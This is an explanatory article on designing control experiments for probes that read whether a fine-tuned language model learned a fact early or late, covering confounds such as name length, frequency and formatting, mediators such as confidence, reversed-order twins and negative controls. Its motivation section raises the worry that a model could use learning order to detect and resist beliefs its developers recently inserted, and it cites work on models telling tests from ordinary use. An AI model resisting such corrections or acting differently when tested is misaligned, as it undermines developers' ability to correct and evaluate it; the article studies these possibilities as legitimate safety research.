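# Control experiments for probes that read when a fine-tuned language model learned a fact

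## What a probe for learning order measures, and what can mislead it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often study what information the activations carry by training a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations alone. They have built probes for part of speech, sentiment, and the type of thing a name refers to, and more recently for learning order, meaning whether the model learned a fact early or late in training.

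The main evidence that such a probe can work comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower body of text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (*Fresh in Memory*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) fine-tuned Meta's small model Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in sequence, each about different people. Their probes then distinguished names in the first dataset from names in the last with about 90% accuracy.

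The result matters for whether a model could recognise beliefs that its developers had recently inserted. Developers can insert a belief by synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on many machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a Llama model adopted such claims even in many domains where it had rated the documents as highly synthetic. Krasheninnikov (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, a short online summary of the study, speculates that a model might use learning order to detect and resist such recent changes. The result supports that worry much less if the probe was detecting some other property of the names.

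### From text to activations

A tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, "The" is token 510. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains in a walkthrough of these models that the model looks up vector 510 in a table called the embedding matrix. This vector is the token's starting activation. Each layer then adds to it in turn, so the activation at any layer is the sum of the starting vector and what the layers have added up to that point.

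Attention is the only component that moves information between tokens, and a token can receive information only from the tokens to its left. In the question "When was Emilee born?", the activation at "When" is therefore the same whatever name follows. The activation at the question mark can carry a lot of information about the name, including how many tokens it took up. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) probes the last token of the prompt because attention at that point has access to the whole text.

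Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, and each layer produces one activation per token, a vector of 2,048 numbers. A 15-token question therefore produces 240 activations. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a separate probe for every combination of layer and token position.

### The probe, and why it needs held-out names

To create a known learning order, an experimenter divides the entities (here, people) into groups and writes one dataset about each group. The model trains on the first dataset, D1, then on D2, and so on. Each block of training is a stage. For a probe that compares two stages, every entity gets a label *y*, 0 for early and 1 for late. Given an activation *h*, a logistic-regression probe computes

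$$p(\text{late}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation, and *b* is an offset. The function σ maps the result to a probability between 0 and 1, and the probe outputs "late" when *p* exceeds one half. The probe therefore places a flat boundary in the space of activations and labels everything on one side late. Training chooses *w* and *b* to minimise the cross-entropy, −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*), averaged over the examples, plus a penalty on large weights. Cross-entropy is largest for confident wrong answers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same objective for probes on a different subject.

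The formula doesn't refer to time, and training puts weight on whatever directions in the activations separate the two groups of examples. "Late" is only the experimenter's label for one group. When the groups are the same size, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

A probe can also score well by memorising individual names. A linear classifier with 2,048 weights and an offset can reproduce any labelling of 2,049 points, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned each English word one of 45 labels at random and trained a linear probe on the activations of ELMo, an older language model. The probe reached 71.2% accuracy on held-out sentences, because most of their words had also occurred in training.

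The remedy is to test the probe on held-out entities, which appear in the language model's fine-tuning data but not in the probe's training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues split the entities of each stage 80:20. In their two-stage version, the model learned about 8,000 people per stage, of whom 6,400 were used to train the probe and 1,600 to test it.

Testing a probe on held-out names rules out memorisation of names, but little else. If the names in late-learned facts differ as a group from those in early-learned facts, the held-out names will differ in the same way, and the probe can use that difference. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the textbook example of a part-of-speech probe that may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. Similarly, a probe that separates early from late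 facts on unseen names may be detecting something correlated with learning order rather than learning order itself.

### Frequency, tokenisation and formatting

The most obvious confounder is frequency. If the last dataset contains twelve sentences about each person and the first only four, the model trains on three times as many sentences about each late name, and a probe may only be separating frequent names from rare ones. The imbalance can also predate fine-tuning. If D1 covers obscure medieval bishops and D6 covers film stars, the model has already been trained on far more text about the people in D6.

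A human reader is less likely to notice differences in tokenisation. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, point out that a tokeniser may keep "Emily" whole but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". *World Properties without World Models* (2026) found that 97% of the names in a set of places and historical figures spanned more than one Pythia token, with a median of three. If the late names happen to split into more tokens than the early ones, a probe can separate the stages by token count.

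Frequency and tokenisation also tend to be correlated, because tokenisers reserve single tokens for common strings. Among first names in Florida's voter register, Nayeem and Rafiei found that an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency was associated with 2.94 times the odds of being a single token in at least one of twelve tokenisers. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) reports the same tendency for older models. An experimenter who finds that stages differ in one of the two should expect them to differ in the other. Tokenisation still seems to matter separately from frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens, matched for frequency, number of letters and other properties, and still found systematic differences at the models' intermediate layers. They could not observe how often each name had occurred in the models' original training data,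 so they do not claim that tokenisation is the cause.

Differences in the format of the text around the name can mislead the probe. Early facts might take the form "When was X born?" and late facts the form "The records show X's birth in 1820". If the test questions keep those forms, the probe can tell early facts from late ones just by recognising the sentence pattern. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found nearly the same problem in research on whether models can tell a test from ordinary use. A logistic-regression probe learned to separate benchmark questions from everyday user requests, and labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests. Devbunova then rewrote everyday requests in benchmark style, for instance as multiple-choice questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests too, but none of the test prompts written in a conversational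 style. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the share of rewritten requests labelled as tests fell to 7.2%.

### Confounds and mediators

All three of these properties are potential confounds, meaning they differ between early and late facts for reasons other than order. A mediator is a property that differs because of order. For example, a model may be more confident about what it learned recently, and a probe could read that confidence. In the two chains below, an arrow means "causes".

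- Confound: learning stage ← choice of dataset → name length → activation → probe's answer
- Mediator: learning stage → confidence → activation → probe's answer

If the probe detects name length, the claim that activations encode learning order is false. The experimenter's choice of data determined both name length and learning stage, so the stage itself did not cause the difference in activations. Training the model in the opposite order would leave the activations just as separable. If the probe detects confidence, the claim is true, because learning order did affect the activations. However, the model would then carry a signal of its confidence, from which an observer can infer recency, rather than a timestamp.

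A probe for learning order could plausibly be reading the model's confidence instead. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of the Pythia and OLMo models and compared the probability each gave to training texts with the position of those texts in the original training run. Later texts got higher probabilities, and in all but six cases the correlation had a p-value of at most about 10⁻⁸. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced the Pythia models, found that training order had little impact on which sequences a model memorised. The two findings are probably compatible, because word-for-word memorisation is a strict yes-or-no test, whereas Kuditipudi and colleagues measured a slight difference in probability that is noisy for any single text and visible only over many.

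Epidemiologists have long made the same distinction. D'Arrigo, Abd El Hafeez and colleagues (2024), in *Common mistakes in biostatistics*, define a confounder as a variable associated with both exposure and outcome but off the causal pathway between them, and a mediator as a variable on that pathway. The standard way to control for a confounder is by matching or restriction when designing the study, or by adjustment when analysing it. For a learning-order probe, this means matching name lengths across stages or comparing only names of one length. If the accuracy then falls to 50%, the original result was an artefact of name length.

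Holding a mediator equal, by contrast, removes part of the effect under study. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, note that if a cause works entirely through one mediator, adjusting for that mediator gives an estimate of exactly zero, although the cause is real. Adjusting can also inflate the estimate. In their simulated example, more education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but adjusting for smoking, which education reduces, raises the estimate to 13 points. So if a probe fell to chance once early and late facts had equal confidence, this would show that the trace of learning order runs through confidence, not that order leaves no trace. To test whether order is the cause at all, the experimenter has to change the order and let confidence change with it.

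The same variable can carry information about both learning order and a confound. Confidence presumably rises with recency, but it also rises with frequency, so if late names occurred more often, a probe that reads confidence is partly reading frequency. D'Arrigo and colleagues concede that the two roles are not always easy to tell apart and that doing so depends on knowing the mechanism. Experimenters who write their own training data at least know which differences they put in it.

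### An invented example: name length

Suppose we have 1,000 early names and 1,000 late names. Of the early names, 80% have two tokens and the rest have three. Of the late names, 80% have three tokens and the rest have two. Suppose also that the model's activations reflect the length of a name but encode nothing about order.

| | Two tokens | Three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Early names | 800 | 200 |
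| Late names | 200 | 800 |

Of the 1,000 three-token names, 800 are late, so the best available estimate of *p* for a three-token name is 0.8. Training pushes *w*·*h* + *b* towards ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.39, for three-token names and towards −1.39 for two-token names. The probe therefore classifies every three-token name as late and every two-token name as early. This is correct for 800 late names and 800 early names out of 2,000, an accuracy of 80%. Held-out names have the same mix of lengths, so accuracy on them is also about 80%.

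A rule that uses only the token count, labeling a fact "late" if it has three tokens, also scores 80%. The same probe scores 80% again when refitted to the model from before fine-tuning, which had learned none of these facts.

The assumption that activations reflect name length is plausible. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found traces of a token's absolute position in the attention patterns of Llama-3.2-1B and two other models, none of which they had fine-tuned. The traces are small, but they are strongest within the first few tokens, where a short question sits. A name that is one token longer moves every later token along by one position. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes a running count of characters from token lengths.

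Balancing name length shows that the probe relies on this confound. Keeping 200 names from each cell of the table, and discarding the other 1,200, lowers the probe's accuracy to 50%. The token-counting rule's accuracy on the original 2,000 names is also the highest a probe could reach using length alone. A probe that scored 90% on those names would have to use something besides length, though not necessarily learning order.

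Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested methods for detecting whether a given text was in a model's training data. On eight published test sets, simple classifiers that never used the model beat the best reported method. One of these sets, WikiMIA, compares Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 with pages from the start of 2023 onwards. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best reported method caught 43.2% of the training texts, while a classifier that looked only at which words occurred caught 94.7%.

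The choice of rule matters, however. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, checked the prompts that several groups use to score probes for test awareness, using AUROC, the chance that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other (0.5 is guessing). Prompt length alone reached only 0.595, while the words of the prompt reached 0.993. An experimenter who had tried only the length rule would have wrongly concluded that the text alone could not separate the classes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* guards against this by training its text-only comparison on all short character sequences in the prompt, which pick up wording and spelling as well as length.

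## Training data that keep names, wording and repetition equal

Before training any probe, an experimenter can write training data in which early and late facts do not differ in frequency, name length or formatting. Krasheninnikov and colleagues did this by making up the names, giving every name the same number of examples, and writing all the examples to the same few patterns.

### Building a model with a known learning order

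The facts come from CVDB, a database of 2.23 million notable people that lists details such as dates, occupation and citizenship. Krasheninnikov and colleagues took 16,000 of these people and replaced each real name with an alias, a random string such as "sjdhf" that stands for the same person in every example. The model may have learned facts about Cleopatra in pretraining, its original training on general text, but not that "sjdhf" stands for her.

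Six question templates cover gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The training data include four of the six for each person, which makes 64,000 examples. One example asks when sjdhf was born and gives the deliberately vague answer "1st century BC". The study adapts its data processing from an earlier experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), where Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues rounded dates to centuries and decades. They worried that an exact birth date like 20 July 356 BC would be almost as good as telling the model that the alias meant Alexander the Great. The model could then link the alias to everything it had read about Alexander, and pretraining frequency would be a confound again.

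The team divided the aliases into either two sets of 8,000 or six of about 2,600, and trained Llama-3.2-1B on each set for five epochs (complete passes through the data). With 128 examples per batch, each stage took 1,250 weight updates in the two-stage version and a little over 400 in the six-stage version.

After fine-tuning, the team put each alias into a question that was not in the training data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations. Nothing in the training data links an alias to a real name, so the model has no correct answer to give, but the probe needs only the activations. The team averaged each probe's accuracy over five random 80:20 splits of the people. A comparison of D1 with D6 therefore uses roughly 530 test people per stage, a third of the 1,600 in the two-stage version.

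### What the probes found

Probes separated D1 from D6 with over 90% accuracy, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported a best figure of 95% in an online summary. Accuracy was lower for stages closer together. Probes separated recent neighbouring stages, such as D5 and D6, more accurately than old ones, such as D1 and D2. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Language models’ activations linearly encode training-order recency*, reported 90% accuracy for two stages and a direction that tracked the order of learning in runs with three and six stages.

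The averages show the same gradation. For each stage, the team computed a centroid, the average activation over all test prompts about that stage's people. They then measured how far each centroid lay along a single direction, the average difference between the centroids of D1 and D6. In all four of the fine-tuning runs they plotted, the six centroids fell in the exact order of training. They computed the direction from only two of those runs, so the other two test whether it generalizes. Six centroids can fall in 720 different orders, so an unrelated direction would rarely produce the right one. Activations for individual people follow the order much less closely than the averages do, and the stages overlap heavily in two-dimensional plots.

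The result holds across several models and more than one way of fine-tuning. With LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, probes on the larger Llama-3.1-8B told D1 from D6 with about 85% accuracy. The team trained one set of added weights through all six stages rather than a separate set for each. The core findings also held for three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. However, these replications use the same kind of dataset, so a flaw in how the data differ between stages would affect every model.

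The study also tested whether a model can report the stage itself. After further fine-tuning on the question of which stage an alias came from, the two-stage model answered correctly for 79.8% of aliases held out from this extra training. This result is relevant to the concern that models may recognise inserted beliefs, but the model could exploit a confound in the data as easily as a probe could.

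### Equal repetition

Each alias occurs in four training examples, and the model trains on each example five times. Every person therefore gets 20 exposures, regardless of stage, so counting exposures could not predict the stage better than chance.

When people have several real names, it is hard to decide which mentions to count. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same factual questions under different names for the same person or thing. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on that model, 23.7% of such question pairs had one right and one wrong answer. Accuracy rose with both the frequency of the particular name and the frequency of the person under all names. Equalising mentions of "David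 Guetta" across training stages could therefore still leave total mentions of him unequal. If a person appears in the data only under a single alias, the two frequencies are the same.

Repeating two facts equally often trains the model equally on both only if each repetition changes the model by a similar amount. Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, so later examples change the model less. Krasheninnikov and colleagues kept the rate constant and, at the start of each stage, reset the optimiser, which turns errors into weight updates.

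A constant learning rate probably makes learning order easier to probe. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compared the target-task accuracy of models trained on two blocks of tasks in opposite orders. For one pair of blocks, putting the more helpful block last raised accuracy by 9.55 percentage points under a decaying learning rate and by 15.12 points under a constant one. If learning order affects activations in a similar way, a probe might find a weaker trace of it in a model trained with the usual decay.

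Even when every fact is repeated equally often, the model may learn some facts better than others because of the stage at which it sees them. In the first stage, it has to learn the question format and the expected kind of answer as well as the facts. By the sixth stage, it has already trained on questions in that format about 260,000 times, so the same 20 exposures may teach it more about each person. This difference is a mediator, and the probe could be detecting how well the model learned a fact rather than when.

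### Equal token counts

All the aliases in the main dataset have three tokens, and those in a second dataset, which uses more natural aliases such as "prickly cyan mouse", all have five. A probe therefore cannot use the length of the name, which was enough for 80% accuracy in the invented example above. Equal length also keeps every later word of the test question at the same position for every person. If some aliases had three tokens and others four, a probe for the position after the third token would receive the end of the name in some cases and the text after it in others.

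Concern about tokenisation predates probes for learning order. In *How BPE Affects Memorization in Transformers*, Kharitonov, Baroni and Hupkes (2021) trained small models on the same text with vocabularies of different sizes. One type of model could memorise about 87% of a set of random labels with a vocabulary of 611 tokens, and over 98% with 18,336. They suspected that larger vocabularies helped by shortening the sequences.

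*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of splitting a word into several tokens. Tokenisers keep common words whole, so a simple comparison of whole and split words would mix the effect of splitting with that of frequency. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary by ranking candidate strings and admitting those above a cutoff, say the first 32,000. The paper compared strings just above and just below the cutoff, which are very similar except that those above it stay whole and those below it are split. In models with 850 million parameters, being a single token made a string about 2.7 times as probable. In the smallest models the factor was as high as 17. If one training stage had more single-token names than another, the model's predictions would differ between them for a reason unrelated to their order.

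Token counts also affect the layer at which information appears. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked the layer at which the correct answer to a factual question first emerged. In Llama3-8B, one-token answers emerged around layer 20, and the first token of longer answers around layer 25. This finding concerns answers rather than names, and the test prompts of Krasheninnikov and colleagues contain no answers, but it suggests that an experimenter who compares probes layer by layer should also keep answer lengths similar across stages. Using the same question templates in every stage partly does this, because short answers such as "male" and longer ones such as "1st century BC" belong to different questions, and every stage includes both questions.

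Even if the aliases have equal token counts, those in D6 might happen to contain more familiar fragments than those in D1, and a probe could then separate the stages without any information about order.

The results at different token positions are evidence against this. Before the alias begins, the test prompts are identical, and so are the activations. In the two-stage model, the average cosine similarity between activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is 1.0000 at the first six positions and drops to about 0.30 at the seventh. A probe at the first six positions therefore can't tell the prompts apart, and a score above 50% there could only have come from an error in the experiment.

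The next few positions are more informative. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the probes pick up no signal until after the first tokens of the alias. At the first alias token, the activation reflects which fragment the model has just read, but that fragment could begin many aliases. If the stages differed much in their opening fragments, a probe should already have detected the difference here. Instead, accuracy was especially high at the end of the alias, after the model had read the whole name, and at the last token of the prompt, mainly in layers 8 to 16 of 16. This fits a signal attached to the person rather than to a fragment of the name. It is weaker evidence against a signal from combinations of fragments, which are complete only later in the alias. Probes scored 50% on the model before fine-tuning, when it read the same tokens, and this is better evidence against such a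 signal.

### Shared wording

Every training stage uses the same question templates, so the sentence pattern doesn't indicate when the model learned a fact. The test asks the same question about everybody and changes only the alias, so any two test prompts differ in only three tokens. By contrast, Devbunova's probe for test awareness could rely on format because its two classes of prompt looked different.

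Using a question that never occurred in training also makes it less likely that the probe detects memory of a particular sentence. The model was trained on questions about when sjdhf was born or what sjdhf did, but never on what sjdhf means, so the trace must carry over to a new question about the same alias.

Even with shared templates, the choice of four questions out of six could differ between stages. If most people in D1 lacked the question about gender and most people in D6 had it, the model would have learned different kinds of facts about the two groups, and a probe might detect that. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not say how they chose the four questions. In their 2023 study, they picked the question to leave out of training at random for each person, a method that would give every stage much the same mix of questions.

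A single set of templates also cannot show whether the probe would still work on text in varied styles, so the second dataset uses many more sentence patterns.

### How people reach their stages

The remaining differences between stages depend on how the experimenters assigned people to them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues write that they partition the people into non-overlapping subsets, but they don't say that they do so at random. The aliases are less of a concern, because the team generated them randomly and made new ones for each run. A name fragment that happened to be more common in one stage's aliases would have to be more common in that stage again in the next run to produce the same direction in the activations.

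New aliases do not balance the facts about the people behind them. The 2023 study ranked people by how many readers their Wikipedia pages had, and took the top 2,000 men and the top 2,000 women. If the later study had taken a similar list, with the men first, and cut it into six in order, D1 would contain the men with the most-read pages and D6 the women with the least-read pages. The model learns the gender of many aliases during fine-tuning, so a probe could tell D1 from D6 by detecting gender. A list sorted by fame might even produce centroids in stage order, since the mix of centuries and occupations would probably shift gradually from one stage to the next.

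This probably did not happen. In the 2023 study, Krasheninnikov and colleagues assigned people to subsets at random, with a new split for every run, and the later study describes its data processing as similar. Probes also scored 50% on a model trained on all six sets mixed together, even though that model had the same opportunity to learn everyone's gender. The later study could have settled the matter more simply by stating how it allocated people.

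Random allocation doesn't make two groups identical, but the differences it leaves are small. Suppose that half of all people have some property, such as an alias that contains a common fragment. Let *q* be the share of test people in a stage who have it. A rule that labels everyone with the property "late" and everyone else "early" has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{q_{\text{late}}-q_{\text{early}}}{2}$$

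With 1,600 test people per stage, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference will be smaller than 3.5 points in 95% of random allocations, which keeps the rule's accuracy between 48.3% and 51.7%. An accuracy of 90% would require a difference of 80 points, as when 90% of late people and 10% of early people have the property.

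If a coin toss decides each person's stage, the stages of the people in the probe's training data are independent of the stages of the held-out people in its test data. A probe that relies only on properties fixed before fine-tuning therefore has an expected test accuracy of 50%, even though its 2,048 weights can combine many properties that each differ slightly between the stages. Its actual accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of test people.

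The team also trained a probe for each of 240 combinations of layer and position, and the best of 240 probes would score higher than a typical one by chance alone. The last column of this table corrects for this by treating the 240 probes as independent, which overstates the effect of chance because neighbouring layers contain much the same information.

| Version | Test people | 95% range for one probe guessing | Typical best of 240 |
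|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 3,200 | 48.3% to 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Six stages, D1 against D6 | about 1,060 | 47.0% to 53.0% | 54.3% |

A chance imbalance in the allocation therefore can't explain an accuracy of 90%. The calculation assumes that the list was shuffled, so it doesn't apply if that step was missed.

### Training a twin in reverse order

A counterbalanced design would also protect against that. The experimenter trains a second model on the same datasets in the opposite order, so that D6 comes first and D1 last. Each dataset keeps its properties, such as name fragments, genders or centuries, and only the order changes.

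The experimenter has to apply the first model's probe to the twin and see which dataset it labels late. If the probe detects order, it should now label D1 late, but if it detects gender, it should still label D6 late. Training a new probe on the twin and checking whether it separates D1 from D6 would not be enough, because if the datasets differed in gender, a new probe would succeed on both models.

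The comparison also shows how much each contributes. Let *g* be the average probe score of people in D6 minus the average score of people in D1. Suppose that learning order contributes an amount *o* to this gap, that fixed differences between the datasets contribute *c*, and that the two simply add up. Then

$$g_{\text{forward}}=o+c,\qquad g_{\text{reverse}}=-o+c$$

so *o* is half the difference between the two gaps and *c* is half their sum. If the gap were 3.0 in the first model and −2.6 in the twin, order would contribute 2.8 and the datasets 0.2.

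This works only if the two models represent order in roughly the same direction. There is some reason to expect this, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the lines of centroids from separate runs were roughly parallel, and that probes trained on two runs with different aliases pointed in related directions. An experimenter who did not want to rely on this could train one probe on activations from both models, holding the same people out of both. Each person would then appear once as early and once as late, so no fixed property of the person could help the probe.

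The twin would not separate order from mediators such as confidence, which reverse along with it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not report training a second model on the same data in reverse order, and no other study of probes for learning order appears to have done so. The closest experiments measure a model's outputs instead of its activations. In *A helps B while B hurts A*, the two runs in each pair used the same examples, number of steps and random seed, so only the order could cause the differences in task accuracy.

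Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two closely matched versions of the Pythia models, one trained on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed, each in its own random order. For texts from the deduplicated collection, they tested whether the probability each 6.9-billion-parameter model assigned to a text correlated with the text's position in the training run on that collection. The correlation was clear for the model trained on the deduplicated collection and almost absent for the other, although both were tested on the same texts. The method was sensitive enough to reveal an apparent documentation error. One smaller model was labelled as trained on the deduplicated collection, but its probabilities correlated with the order of the original collection (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

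When random aliases are randomly assigned to stages, a twin would probably confirm what the existing checks suggest. It would be more useful for ordinary documents, where no one can give every name three tokens or every fact the same wording. A probe study could start from the versions of OLMo 2, an openly documented model family, that Kuditipudi and colleagues used. These models had trained on the same 50 billion tokens in three different random orders, at two model sizes. The signal would probably be much fainter than in a model that trained on every alias 20 times. In the pretrained models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, the correlation between a text's probability and its place in training was typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

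## Checks that should come out at chance

An experimenter can run a negative control by removing the order of training, rather than reversing it, and keeping the names, facts and wording the same. A probe that detects learning order should then do no better than guessing. If it still succeeds, it must be using something else.

A negative control can reveal a confound only if it leaves that confound in place. If removing the order in which the model learned the facts also removes the confound, the probe will fall to chance and the confound will go unnoticed.

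### Three checks at 50%

Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran three negative controls, and their probes scored 50% on each. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on the data from all six stages mixed together, so that no group of people came earlier than another. In the second, they took activations from a model they had not fine-tuned. In the third, they shuffled the "early" and "late" labels given to the probe.

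The check on the mixed-data model rules out the most alternative explanations. A probe on this model can detect a gender imbalance, or any other fixed difference between the datasets, as easily as a probe on the sequential model can. A score of 50% is therefore evidence against almost all such differences, including ones nobody thought to look for.

Training a control model on mixed data does not rule out side effects of training in stages. If a model trained in stages learns D6 better than D1, mixing the data removes that difference along with the order. A chance result on the control therefore doesn't show whether the probe reads a direct trace of the order or a side effect, such as how well the model learned each fact.

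Mixing also removes the grouping by stage. In sequential training, the model sees everyone in D1 during one stage and everyone in D6 during another. Each stage could affect the activations in its own way, unrelated to its position in the order, and a probe that compares two stages would detect the difference. The centroids line up in the order of training, which is evidence against this explanation, because six arbitrary effects would be unlikely to produce that order.

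Probing the untuned model tests for cues in the aliases themselves, such as their length or fragments. Only this check isolates those cues, because the untuned model has learned nothing about the people. It can also read exactly the aliases that the sequential model learned, whereas the mixed-data model may have read different ones, because the team generated new aliases for each run. However, the untuned model hasn't learned that "sjdhf" was a man or how many training examples mention him, so this check cannot reveal an imbalance in gender or in the number of examples per person.

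Of these checks, shuffling the labels rules out the fewest alternative explanations. It breaks the labels' link to learning order, but also their link to every confound. In the invented example where name length alone gave 80% accuracy, shuffling would bring the probe down to 50% and the flaw would stay hidden. The check can expose a mistake in the probing procedure, such as putting the same person in both the training and the test data. If both copies received the same random label, the probe could memorise it in training and repeat it in testing.

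The table shows what each check would find if the probe's success came entirely from one source.

| Source of the probe's success | Mixed-data model | Untuned model | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late names are longer | above 50% | above 50% | 50% |
| Late people are more often men | above 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Late people have more training examples | above 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The same people are in the probe's training and test data | above 50% | above 50% | above 50% |
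| The model is more confident about recent facts | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report the results as 50%, without a margin of error. Guessing rarely scores above 53% with this many test people, so a cue that raised accuracy to 55% would have been easy to notice. A cue that added only a percentage point or two might have gone unnoticed, but it could not explain an accuracy of 90%.

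Random labels were more informative when the team compared probes from separate fine-tuning runs, which pointed in related directions. The team used them to test whether any two probes on this model would look alike simply because its activations always have much the same shape. When they trained the probes from one run on random labels, the similarity fell to zero.

### Control tasks and selectivity

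Random labels entered probing research because of a different worry, that a probe might learn a task by itself rather than find the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang used their test with random word labels, which they call a control task, to define

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe that identified parts of speech from ELMo's activations had a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points (97.2% accuracy on the real task minus 71.2% on the control task). A small neural network with one hidden layer had a selectivity of only 4.5 points (97.3% minus 92.8%). The network was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues still recommend that probing studies report a control task and use the simplest probe that works.

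For learning order, the control task has less to offer. Hewitt and Liang point out that the best possible score depends on how many test words also occurred in the probe's training data. Let *s* be their share, and *c* the accuracy of guessing on the rest. The ceiling is then

$$s+(1-s)\,c$$

With two labels and 95% of the test words already familiar, the ceiling is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 97.5%. In the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, no test alias appears in the probe's training data, so *s* is 0 and the expected score is 50%. This holds for any probe and any model, because learning one person's random label doesn't help a probe guess another's. A probe with 90% accuracy therefore has a selectivity of 40 points, its accuracy minus chance.

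The control task would be useful if an experimenter held out questions instead of people. A probe trained on "What does sjdhf mean?" and tested on "Who is sjdhf?" could reuse a label it had memorised for sjdhf. Repeating the test with random labels would show how much of the probe's accuracy came from this memorisation.

High selectivity doesn't rule out confounds either. In the name-length example, the probe scores 80% with the true labels and 50% with random ones. Its selectivity is 30 points, more than that of Hewitt and Liang's linear probe, even though the activations contain no information about order. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the property.

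*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) raised another objection, that control-task accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang had argued that only the probe can learn a control task, because the activations can't contain randomly assigned labels. If so, the choice of activations shouldn't matter. But when Li and her colleagues reset GPT-2's weights to random values, control-task accuracy fell from 48.75% to 35.76% for a logistic-regression probe and from 69.58% to 45.71% for a small neural network. The score evidently depends on how easily a probe can tell words apart in the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise.

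Another reason not to rely on the untuned model alone is that twenty rounds of training on an alias may make its fragments easier to read from the activations. A cue that was too faint before fine-tuning could then become usable. The mixed-data model controls for this because it has had as much training on its own aliases.

Untrained models can score well above chance. Hewitt and Liang also probed a network with random weights that received ELMo's basic word vectors as input. The probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for the trained version. A word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech, so training could add little. A random alias should carry no information about its stage, so an untuned model is a much better control for learning order than for grammar.

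### Classifiers that see only the text

An experimenter can also run a text-only baseline, a classifier that tries to predict the label from the words or tokens of each test prompt without using the language model. For learning order, it might count which fragments occur in each alias. If it scores well above 50%, the text alone contains information about the stage.

A text-only classifier overlaps with the untuned-model check, but each can catch cues the other misses. The classifier can use a cue that the language model happens not to represent, and its weights show which words or fragments are responsible. However, simple word counts can't capture meaning or style, which a language model's activations often do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline. This probably matters little with randomly generated aliases, but it would be a serious omission with ordinary documents.

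The best evidence for that comes from membership inference, the attempt to detect a model's training texts. Das and colleagues beat the published methods with text-only rules, some of them very crude. On WikiMIA, for example, they looked for the latest date mentioned in each text. This caught 52.3% of the training texts at a 5% false-alarm rate, more than the best method that used a model.

Narrowing the gap in dates did not solve the problem. One test set compared scientific papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which came out that month, or "iccvfinalcopy", a term connected with a conference whose deadline fell in March. A rule based on individual words still caught 2.7% of the training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.5% caught by the best published method. A learning-order study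 that used real documents would have the same problem if its later stages contained more recent writing.

Holding out entities removes only some of the cues that let a classifier score above chance. On a test set of book excerpts, a word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 91.4%. When Das and colleagues split the excerpts so that no author appeared in both the training and test halves, the AUROC fell only to 80.3%. The remaining cues came from differences between the two groups of books as a whole, not from particular authors.

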